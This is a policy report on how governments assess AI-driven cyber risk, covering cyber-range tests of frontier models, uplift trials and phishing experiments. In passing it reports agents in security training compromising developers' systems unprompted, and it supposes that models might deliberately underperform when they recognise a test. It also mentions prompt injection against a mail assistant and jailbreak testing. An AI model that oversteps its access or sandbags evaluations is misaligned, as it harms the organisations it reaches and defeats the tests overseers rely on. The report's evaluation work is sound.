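# AI-Driven Cyber Risk: What Governments Know, What They Do Not, and How the Gaps Affect International Negotiation

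## What governments are trying to judge

AI-driven cyber risk is the change in the likelihood or severity of cyber harm caused by attackers using artificial intelligence or by AI systems acting on their own. Criminals and states broke into computer networks long before language models existed, and would continue to do so without them. Governments are therefore trying to judge how much worse or better AI makes an existing problem.

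Governments discuss AI-driven cyber risk in several forums. The Global Mechanism, the UN's standing forum on state behaviour in cyberspace, held its first substantive plenary in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate UN meeting on AI in general, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets again in New York in May 2027. Outside the UN, governments have met at AI summits in Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies, also discuss the issue.

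Governments draw much of their shared understanding from two scientific assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) grew out of the Bletchley summit and drew on more than 100 experts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, published a preliminary report in July 2026.

### An ordinary ransomware case

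This example is invented, but attacks like it are common. A criminal group wants to extort money from a regional hospital with ransomware, software that scrambles an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The program that hospital staff use to log in from home has a vulnerability, a weakness in the code that an outsider can use to take control. The program's maker has published a patch, or corrected version, but the hospital has not installed it. The group gets an exploit, code that uses the weakness to gain access. The group then moves from the log-in server to the machines that hold patient records, copies the records, scrambles the originals and sends its demand.

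Security specialists call such a sequence an attack chain. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, attackers identify targets and vulnerabilities, develop and deploy their means of attack, and then keep their access long enough to steal data or destroy systems. Different groups can carry out different steps. *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper from the Paris Peace Forum, an organisation that brings together governments, companies and civil society, describes "initial access brokers" who break into networks and sell the access to ransomware crews. Defenders can break the chain at many points. If the hospital had installed the patch, the attackers could not have got in this way. With good offline backups, it could have restored its files without paying, though the thieves would still have had their copies.

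Attackers can use AI at almost every stage. It could draft a convincing email to a receptionist, search the log-in program for flaws, or write the code that scrambles the files. Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems are particularly good at discovering vulnerabilities and writing code. They conclude that AI has so far mostly sped up or multiplied existing kinds of attack and has seldom created new ones. The attack on the hospital would therefore look much the same with or without AI, which is a large part of why the evidence is hard to interpret.

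How much the AI does by itself varies too. An AI agent is a computer system that can plan and use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal without a person approving each step. The Paris Peace Forum distinguishes three degrees of autonomy. In assistive use, a member of the group asks a chatbot to repair a faulty script. In agentic use, someone sets an agent to work on the hospital's network and checks on it from time to time. In fully autonomous operation, no person meaningfully intervenes between the start of the attack and the ransom note. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of February 2026 nobody had reported a real-world attack that a general-purpose AI system carried out from end to end. In July, the Forum still called full autonomy uncommon in real operations.

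### Five questions

A government that wants to know how worried to be about the hospital, and about the thousands of organisations like it, has five things to find out:

1. What can AI do? This is capability: what a system can do in a cyber task under stated test conditions.
2. Who uses it? Misuse means that someone actually uses an AI system to carry out or support an attack.
3. How much does it add? Uplift is how much better, faster or cheaper an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would do without it.
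4. What harm follows?
5. How much do defenders gain from the same tools?

Governments are trying to judge what AI systems can do, whether people are misusing them, and what the consequences are. A firm answer to one of these questions leaves the next open, so governments cannot infer misuse or its consequences from capability alone. The Paris Peace Forum observes that most governance work of the past three years went into assessing capability, while the study of actual misuse and its consequences lagged behind.

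If a laboratory shows that an AI model can find the flaw in the hospital's log-in program and write a working exploit, it does not follow that the ransomware group will use the model. The group may not have access to it. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) records that developers limited some of their strongest cyber models to selected organisations in 2026. Or the group may not need the model, because it can get in more easily with a stolen password from an access broker. A poor test result does not rule out misuse either, since a model that cannot break into anything can still write the email to the receptionist.

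If the police seized the group's laptops and found that a chatbot wrote the scrambling code, they would know that the group used AI, but not whether it could have written the code itself in an afternoon, or bought it. Judging uplift requires a comparison with the same attack by the same people without AI, which never happened and so can't be found on a seized laptop. INTERPOL makes a similar point in its contribution to the Paris Peace Forum's white paper, saying that identifying AI use is only the start and that the challenge is to understand how AI changed the nature, scale and impact of a crime. The Forum goes further, arguing that for most purposes policymakers can now assume that attackers use AI, and should ask what it adds and what effects it has.

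How much AI helps will differ from one attacker to another. Bengio and colleagues reviewed trends in data theft and ransomware between 2024 and 2025. They judge that AI's contribution was limited and probably secondary to other causes, but that some of the attackers would be unlikely to have acted without it. AI might save an experienced group a few hours but enable a beginner to carry out a first successful attack. Averaging the two hides the effect on the beginner, who may be the attacker a government cares about most.

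The same amount of uplift can also lead to different amounts of harm. In a hypothetical example, a ransomware group spends 20 working days on each victim: 4 on breaking in, 4 on moving through the network and 12 on negotiating and laundering the payment. An AI tool that makes breaking in four times as fast cuts the total to 17 days, so the group can attack about 18% more victims in a year. If the group had been unable to break in without the tool but could do the other steps, the tool would take it from no victims to several. The harm from each extra attack depends on the victim. A hospital with recent backups may be disrupted for a weekend, while one without them may cancel operations for a month.

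Defenders can use AI too. The supplier of the log-in program can use the same kind of model to check its own code and correct the flaw before any criminal finds it. This helps the hospital only if somebody installs the correction, which in the example nobody did. Attackers may also find it easier to adopt new tools. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security products, which holds back defenders in sectors where reliability is essential but does not hold back criminals. The net result is usually called the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given change makes successful attack or successful defence relatively easier and cheaper. The Paris Peace Forum treats the balance as unsettled. Attackers face fewer constraints in the short term, and some practitioners expect defenders to gain the larger long-term advantages.

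If the number of ransomware victims stays flat for two years, AI may have made no difference, or it may have helped attackers and defenders about equally. In the first case, a ban on models with strong cyber abilities would change little for hospitals. In the second, it could leave hospitals worse off if their suppliers obeyed the ban and criminals did not.

### Tool, target and threat

Much confusion in this area comes from conflating the roles AI can play. According to a United Nations transcript, at one of the first side events of the Global Mechanism's July plenary, the host from the Paris Peace Forum distinguished between AI for cyber security, AI that adversaries misuse, and the security of AI systems themselves. AI is a tool in the first two cases, used by the hospital's defenders or its attackers, and a target in the third.

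An attacker can target an AI system without using AI. If the hospital uses an AI assistant to sort its incoming mail, a criminal can hide an instruction in a message to try to make the assistant forward patient files. Specialists call this prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues also describe poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information that a system relies on, and tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development so that it later behaves as they wish. These attacks are relevant to the five questions only where they change the evidence, for instance because a defender gains less from a security agent that has been hijacked.

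They can also mislead readers who take a number out of context. For example, the UN Scientific Panel cites attack success rates as high as 84% on widely deployed coding agents. That figure measures how often attacks on AI agents succeeded, not how often AI agents succeed in breaking into hospitals.

AI can also be the threat itself, when an agent does damage that nobody asked for. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cyber security training and tests compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI was running the agents but not misusing them, so a policy aimed only at criminals would not have addressed the problem. The definition of AI-driven cyber risk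 therefore includes agents acting on their own.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how to respond before the five questions have good answers. Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* uses the same term but emphasizes the risk of waiting, because policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

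The two statements are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, and the Panel cites the earlier report when it describes the dilemma. Their agreement shows that the idea has reached the UN, but does not independently confirm it.

Evidence about AI-driven cyber risk quickly goes out of date. The UN Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, if a study of ransomware crews takes a year to run and publish, leading systems will by then be able to handle tasks three to eight times as long as when it began. The measure covers software work in general, so it is only a rough guide to cyber attacks. The delay also differs between the five questions, and the earliest evidence is the furthest removed from the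 harm governments want to prevent. A laboratory can test a new model's capability within days or weeks, but the harm shows up only after criminals have adopted the model, attacked people with it and had their attacks discovered and counted.

In the hospital's case, an official might be considering a rule that would reserve the strongest cyber models for vetted users. If the official acts now, the rule may keep a useful tool from the small firm that maintains the hospital's log-in program, while the criminals switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run it out of the developer's sight. If the official waits for proof that AI is increasing attacks on hospitals, that proof may come only after hospitals have been attacked. Most governments can do little on their own to shorten this wait. The UN Scientific Panel reports that most countries, including many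 advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to better tests and to monitoring of AI systems after release. How much these measures would help depends on where the gaps are.

### Where the cyber evidence is thin

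The *International AI Safety Report 2026* briefly lists evidence gaps specific to cyber attacks, beginning with tests, which can overstate or understate the danger. A benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, overstates a model's ability if the model saw the answers during training. It can understate the danger when a model gets stuck at a point where a criminal working with it could easily help. Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. The report notes accounts of outside groups using scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives a model tools and organises its work, to get more cyber ability out of some models than tests before release had found.

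These errors do not reliably cancel out. Leaked answers might inflate a score while weak scaffolding lowers it, and one cannot tell from the score alone which error is larger.

Evidence of attackers' adoption of AI comes mainly from incident reports and from the threat intelligence that companies publish about the attackers they track. Bengio and colleagues write that such sources rarely show with confidence that AI caused a trend. If reported attacks on hospitals rise by a third, AI may be helping the attackers, but more criminals may also have entered the business for other reasons, or hospitals may have become better at noticing intrusions. The Report therefore concludes that there is strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but that it remains uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

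The UN Scientific Panel's list of evidence gaps includes jobs, the environment, and chemical and biological misuse, but not cyber attacks. The panel presents the list as examples, so the omission does little to show that its members consider questions about cyber attacks settled.

Bengio and colleagues use "attribution" for the step from a trend to its cause, but diplomats usually mean establishing which state or group carried out an attack, or actor attribution. Establishing that an attacker used AI, and what the AI contributed, is an AI-involvement finding. An investigator may know which group attacked a hospital without knowing how it wrote its software, or may recognise AI-written code without knowing who ran it.

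## Controlled tests of AI systems

Capability is the easiest of the five questions to study, because a tester can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release. AI developers and private firms run similar tests.

### Single challenges and cyber ranges

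The simplest test, the capture-the-flag challenge, comes from security competitions. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. A program can check the answer, so testers can run many attempts without marking each one by hand. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, completed such challenges 73% of the time.

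Tests like these become less useful as models improve, because a test cannot distinguish a model that completes every task from a better one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a set of cyber challenges.

A single challenge also leaves out most of the attack chain. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it is 90% reliable at each step, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 96% reliability it succeeds about 27% of the time, and at 98% about 52% of the time. A model that can retry failed steps will do better, but this compounding is one reason small gains on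 single tasks can lead to sudden gains on whole attacks.

Testers therefore also use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must move from one machine to the next. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network, much as a ransomware group does when it buys entry from a broker.

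### Estimating a task horizon

A task horizon puts test results on a single scale, so testers can track progress from one model to the next. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the institute's method. The first step is to give each task in a set of short, self-contained cyber challenges a length, which is the time a human expert would need. Experts completed over a third of the tasks while being timed, and AISI relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

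AISI then runs a model on all the tasks and looks at how its success rate falls as they get longer. The usual way to summarise such results is with a logistic curve:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls off. A hypothetical model with $h$ = 64 minutes and $k$ = 1 succeeds on 50% of tasks that take an expert 64 minutes, 67% of those that take 32 minutes and 80% of those that take 16. Its horizon is therefore 64 minutes at 50% reliability and 16 minutes at 80%, so any quoted horizon needs to come with its threshold. AISI mostly uses 80%. It put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, at 16 minutes. This figure refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may need more or less time.

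The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against time and fit an exponential curve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The revision raises the horizon's estimated growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

The estimate does not depend much on any one model. When AISI left out models one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that makes similar estimates for software engineering, imply 4.2 months. This support is useful but partial because METR tests many of the same models and also measures difficulty by human working time. Both estimates are less reliable if working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. AISI says that models struggle with some tasks people do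 quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one should have taken almost two years. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all of AISI's eight-hour tasks on every attempt. AISI had only six tasks of that length, the longest of them 12 hours, so it can tell that such models have a long horizon, but not how long it is. In May, it also could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

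### The ranges in 2026

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of that network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

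GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyber attacks is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, developers can't easily build a good coding model without it. Sources differ on how often GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) gives AISI's April figure as two attempts in ten, while AISI's own May post gives three.

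That post also included results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A government that had approved "Mythos Preview" based on the first test would have approved a weaker version than the one Anthropic had a few weeks later.

The newest results date from 1 December. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI describes its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had planted a weak route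 for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one and followed many standard defensive practices, so a model had to find a way through that the designers did not know about.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished; an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines about a break-in that took five hours and cost $50 refer to the fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that the five months of human work often compared with those five hours were spent building the network, not attacking it.

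The models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. The December results supersede that finding, at least on a test network, so a negotiator who still quotes it is describing models from before Mythos.

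A second evaluator, Irregular, also found a jump, using different tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges that Irregular rates as easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are at best a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI. Still, GPT-6 Astra scored 11 out of 11 in AISI's test and zero on the Elite challenges, so a perfect score on one difficult test does not imply success on another.

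### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model finishes The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, its observed success rate is 30%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 65%, three or fewer successes would occur in only about one in 40 series of ten attempts, and at 7%, three or more would be about as rare. This range is called a 95% confidence interval. The table gives it for the main results, calculated with the standard exact method.

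| Model and range | Runs completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview (May), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview (May), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals in the two rows for The Last Ones overlap heavily. If the April and May versions of Mythos were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. Better evidence that the May version had improved is that it finished Cooling Tower, which the April version never did. Luck can't plausibly explain the December results, because even the bottom of their interval is above 70%.

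More runs would narrow these ranges. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of 21% to 40%. At $168 a run, 100 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $17,000, a small sum given the decisions that governments might base on the results.

A larger problem is that all 23 completed Astra runs took place on one network, which may happen to suit these models. More runs on that network would not show how the models would do on other hardened networks, because the sample would still include only one network.

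### From the range to a real network

It is unclear how much these results apply to the hospital in the ransomware example or to a large bank, because the test conditions differ from real life in several ways that skew the results in different directions.

The most important difference is that nobody was defending the ranges. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them, and in The Last Ones a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore overstate how well models would do against a defended network. A model that needs 15 hours and sets off many alarms may do badly against a bank whose security team works through the night. How much the results overstate the threat depends on the victim. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks overnight, and for them a range without defenders is fairly realistic.

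AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, meaning the training and filters that lead them to refuse harmful requests. The results are therefore higher than a member of the public could achieve with the released product. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals are irrelevant to an attacker who has stolen the model, and a model that refuses 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of tests may still help someone who keeps trying new tricks. Testing without safeguards is the right choice for a government that wants to know how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands.

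A mistake in the December set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. This biases the results upwards as a measure of whether a model could break in from outside, but it matters less when assessing a criminal group that buys access. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

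The test network could bias the results in either direction. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud services or real users. This gives a model less to search through, but also fewer mistakes to exploit, such as an employee clicking on a malicious link. Experts also reviewed the network's security, and few hospitals have had such a review. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, including reusing exposed log-in details, so real networks can be easier to break into than those built for tests.

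Training on test data may greatly inflate scores on public benchmarks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, but 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. Some of that gap may exist because the newer flaws are harder. Memorised knowledge can also be dangerous, since an attacker who knows about every published flaw is a threat to a hospital that has not installed its patches. Memorised answers are a much smaller worry for Zero Energy, which AISI built privately and had never used before.

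Other conditions make models look weaker than they are. AISI measures task horizons with a simple scaffold, which it acknowledges lowers success rates. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites work in which an automated search found better surrounding software, which contributed a lot to an open-weight model's results. AISI also accepts that more time or different prompting might have changed the outcome when GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy.

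Test results also depend on how much computing power the evaluator allows. AISI's horizon tests stop a model after 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million on the two earlier ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on those ranges and found that each tenfold increase in the computing budget produced about the same amount of further progress, with no plateau observed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* likewise concludes that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. Tests with small budgets therefore underestimate what models can do, especially when used by a well-funded state.

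Test results are harder to correct when a model recognises the test, because the direction of the bias is unknown. The model might hold back if it predicts that a high score would lead to restrictions. It might also attack more freely because no real system is at risk, or keep searching for a way in because test networks usually have one. An attacker could exploit the last two tendencies by telling a model that a real network is an exercise.

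The biases that lower test results mostly concern the model, which could do more with better tools and a larger budget. The main biases that raise results concern the target and the public's access to the model. Thesis9 quotes AISI's advice to read the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do on similar networks, but it does not mean they would succeed at least as often against a defended bank, because nobody has run that test.

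### The dispute over small open models

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered the model so dangerous that it set up an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Some people thought the danger was exaggerated. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks. This counts against the idea that Mythos was unique, but it does not make Mythos less capable, and the existence of a second such model gives a government worried about Mythos more reason for concern.

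A more serious challenge is the claim that small open-weight models could reproduce much of what Mythos found, in which case limiting access to Mythos would achieve little.

Whether the claim holds depends on what "reproduce" means. One possible test is to give a small model only the piece of code containing a flaw that Mythos found, and ask whether anything is wrong. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise the flaw when looking at the right spot, but Mythos had to find that spot first. If a program has 10,000 pieces of code, one of them seriously flawed, a small model that wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones may well catch the flaw, but somebody would also have to check about 500 false alarms. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program without hints, count the false alarms, and test whether each model can turn its discovery into a working exploit.

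The best controlled evidence comes from tests of larger open-weight models, so it is only indirect evidence about small ones. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the leading models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading US models averaged 76%, The Decoder reports. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the US models. It finished the range once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. With so few attempts, the completion counts alone are only suggestive, but Kimi K3 also trailed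 the US models in exploit scores and average steps.

Sceptics can cite other AISI results. Import AI (2026) reports that on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The Decoder notes that the open-weight models' results may be slightly too low because AISI had not tuned its set-up for them. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026, but AISI warns against that inference because the lag does not predict whether they will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

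The evidence partly supports both sides. Open-weight models come close on narrow skills, but as of July they were well behind on writing the most serious exploits and on completing a whole attack. Neither set of tests compares a small model with Mythos on the same unlabelled programs, and settling the original claim would require that comparison.

The published gap is also larger than the difference a criminal would find between the models. The two institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off, a condition not normally available to the public. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone with its parameters could try to remove them. The capability measured for Kimi K3 is therefore close to what a criminal would get, but most criminals would get less from the US models than the institutes measured.

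### What is missing

The most obvious gap in these tests is the lack of active defenders, which AISI has itself acknowledged. In April, it wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy, eight months later, had stronger defences but still had nobody to respond to attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders. Such tests are expensive because they need skilled people, and the results depend on how good those people are. A useful series would run the same model against the same network with no defenders, with an ordinary company's security staff, and with an expert team. Comparing the success rates would directly measure how much the missing defenders matter, which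 researchers can now only guess.

Governments also lack an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) called existing cyber evaluations "ad-hoc" and proposed organising them around the stages of an attack. Developers still mostly set their own thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest cyber rating, if it can write working exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers that its December results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. That is a reasonable reading, but another government could question whether a network without defenders is hardened, and no shared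 rule would settle the matter. A common standard would have to specify the number of runs, the number of different networks, the computing budget, the starting access and the state of the safeguards.

Finally, no second team has repeated the Zero Energy test. Irregular's results support the finding that GPT-6 Astra is much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they come from other tasks. AISI plans to run models from other developers on the range, which will help with comparisons but will not reveal errors in the range itself, like the one that gave the models extra access in December. To find such errors, outsiders would need the range and versions of the models without safeguards, and few governments can get those versions. If AISI published the range, future models might be trained on it. AISI could instead lend a copy in confidence to another country's institute, which would run the same models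 with its own staff and tools.

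## Experiments on how much AI helps people attack

To measure uplift, researchers give two groups of similar people the same task and let only one group use AI. They usually assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. If 30% of the people with AI succeed and 20% of the people without it do, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points.

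The estimate of how much AI helps depends on what the group without AI may use. Attackers without AI still have search engines and published hacking tools, so a fair trial lets this group use them too. Otherwise the estimate includes help that people could have found elsewhere.

### Whose uplift matters to which policy

Uplift for novices matters most to a government deciding which safeguards to require in products that anyone can use. Far more people lack hacking skills than have them, so even a small rise in each person's chance of success could produce many new attackers. AI may mainly save time for skilled criminals, like the group that attacked the hospital. A government worried about them might push for faster patching or limit the strongest cyber models to vetted users. Well-funded teams, many of which work for states, are harder to restrain with safeguards because they might steal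 a model or build their own. Agreements between states and better protection against model theft are more relevant to them.

AI developers' rules refer to different attackers too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds above which companies say a model is too risky without extra precautions. Amazon's threshold concerns help for a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Microsoft's covers people of low to medium skill, while OpenAI's describes what the model can do without specifying a user. A trial with complete beginners would therefore be relevant to Microsoft's threshold but much less so to Amazon's.

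### Phishing trials

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving away a password, opening a harmful file or paying money. It is the easiest kind of attack to study with human subjects, because researchers can send harmless imitations and count how many people click.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly divided 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups. Of those sent an ordinary spam email, 12% clicked on the link. Among those sent emails by human experts, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent by itself. When a person could correct the AI's work first, 56% clicked. A journal article by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*,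 reports the same number of participants and the same click rates, so it is not a second confirmation.

The gap between 12% and 54% does not measure uplift, because a skilled attacker without AI would not have sent the spam. The comparison with the experts is more useful and shows no difference in clicks, but with about 25 people in each group, the true rates could differ by up to 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote to each person individually.

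The clearer gain was in time. The researchers took 34 minutes on average to research and write a personalized email by hand, and under three minutes to check and correct an AI draft. The fully automatic version cost about four cents per email.

In a much larger trial, personalized phishing emails written by a person still drew more clicks than those written by AI. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university. Small AI models running on the researchers' own computers wrote personalized emails using what a web search found about each recipient, and 10.0% of recipients clicked. The rate for generic emails was about 4%, whether AI or a person wrote them. When a senior researcher wrote the emails with the same information and seven minutes for each, the rate was 24.2%, based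 on 99 delivered emails.

The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, which probably overstates its effect. They could write personal emails only to people with information online, but sent most of the generic emails to people without any. Among staff with information online, the average click rate for generic emails was about 7% when AI wrote them and 5% when a person did. The click rate for personal emails was about one and a half to two times as high. This estimate is rough because only about 300 staff with information online received each generic email.

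The two trials reached different results on whether AI can match an expert, perhaps partly because they used different models. Heiding's team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time, while Czybik and colleagues chose weaker models that an attacker could run privately. Czybik's team also had to warn staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates in their trial.

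In both trials, AI helped more with volume than with persuasion. A person with a 24.2% success rate would have to write about 1,360 emails to match the 330 clicks that the AI emails got in the German trial. At seven minutes each, that would take about 160 hours. The AI emails cost about $100 in total. A skilled phisher gains a lot from this when trying to reach every hospital employee in a country, but little when trying to deceive one particular hospital director.

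### From a click to a loss

Someone who clicks a link in a phishing email may not go on to type in a password. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) counted the two steps separately in a large organisation. Of 227 people sent one AI-written email, 40 clicked and 15 entered data. Of 225 sent the human-written equivalent, 22 clicked and 12 entered data. The AI-written email got almost twice as many clicks, but chance could easily explain the small difference in how many people entered data.

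A stolen password may not lead to a breach either. The hospital might require a second proof of identity at log-in, or notice the intruder before any damage is done. Phishing researchers stop at the click or the password for good ethical reasons, so their trials cannot measure money lost or networks breached. Some trials also lack a comparison group. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) found that 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written emails. This demonstrates a danger, but without a comparison group it cannot show uplift.

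Breaches rise less than proportionally with clicks, because an attacker often needs only one working password. If one recipient in 200 gives one away, a campaign against an organisation with 100 staff has a 39% chance of getting at least one password, and tripling the rate raises that to 78%. Against an organisation with 1,000 staff, the chance is already over 99% at the lower rate, so better emails can add little. On these assumptions, better phishing emails raise the risk more for a small clinic than for a large hospital.

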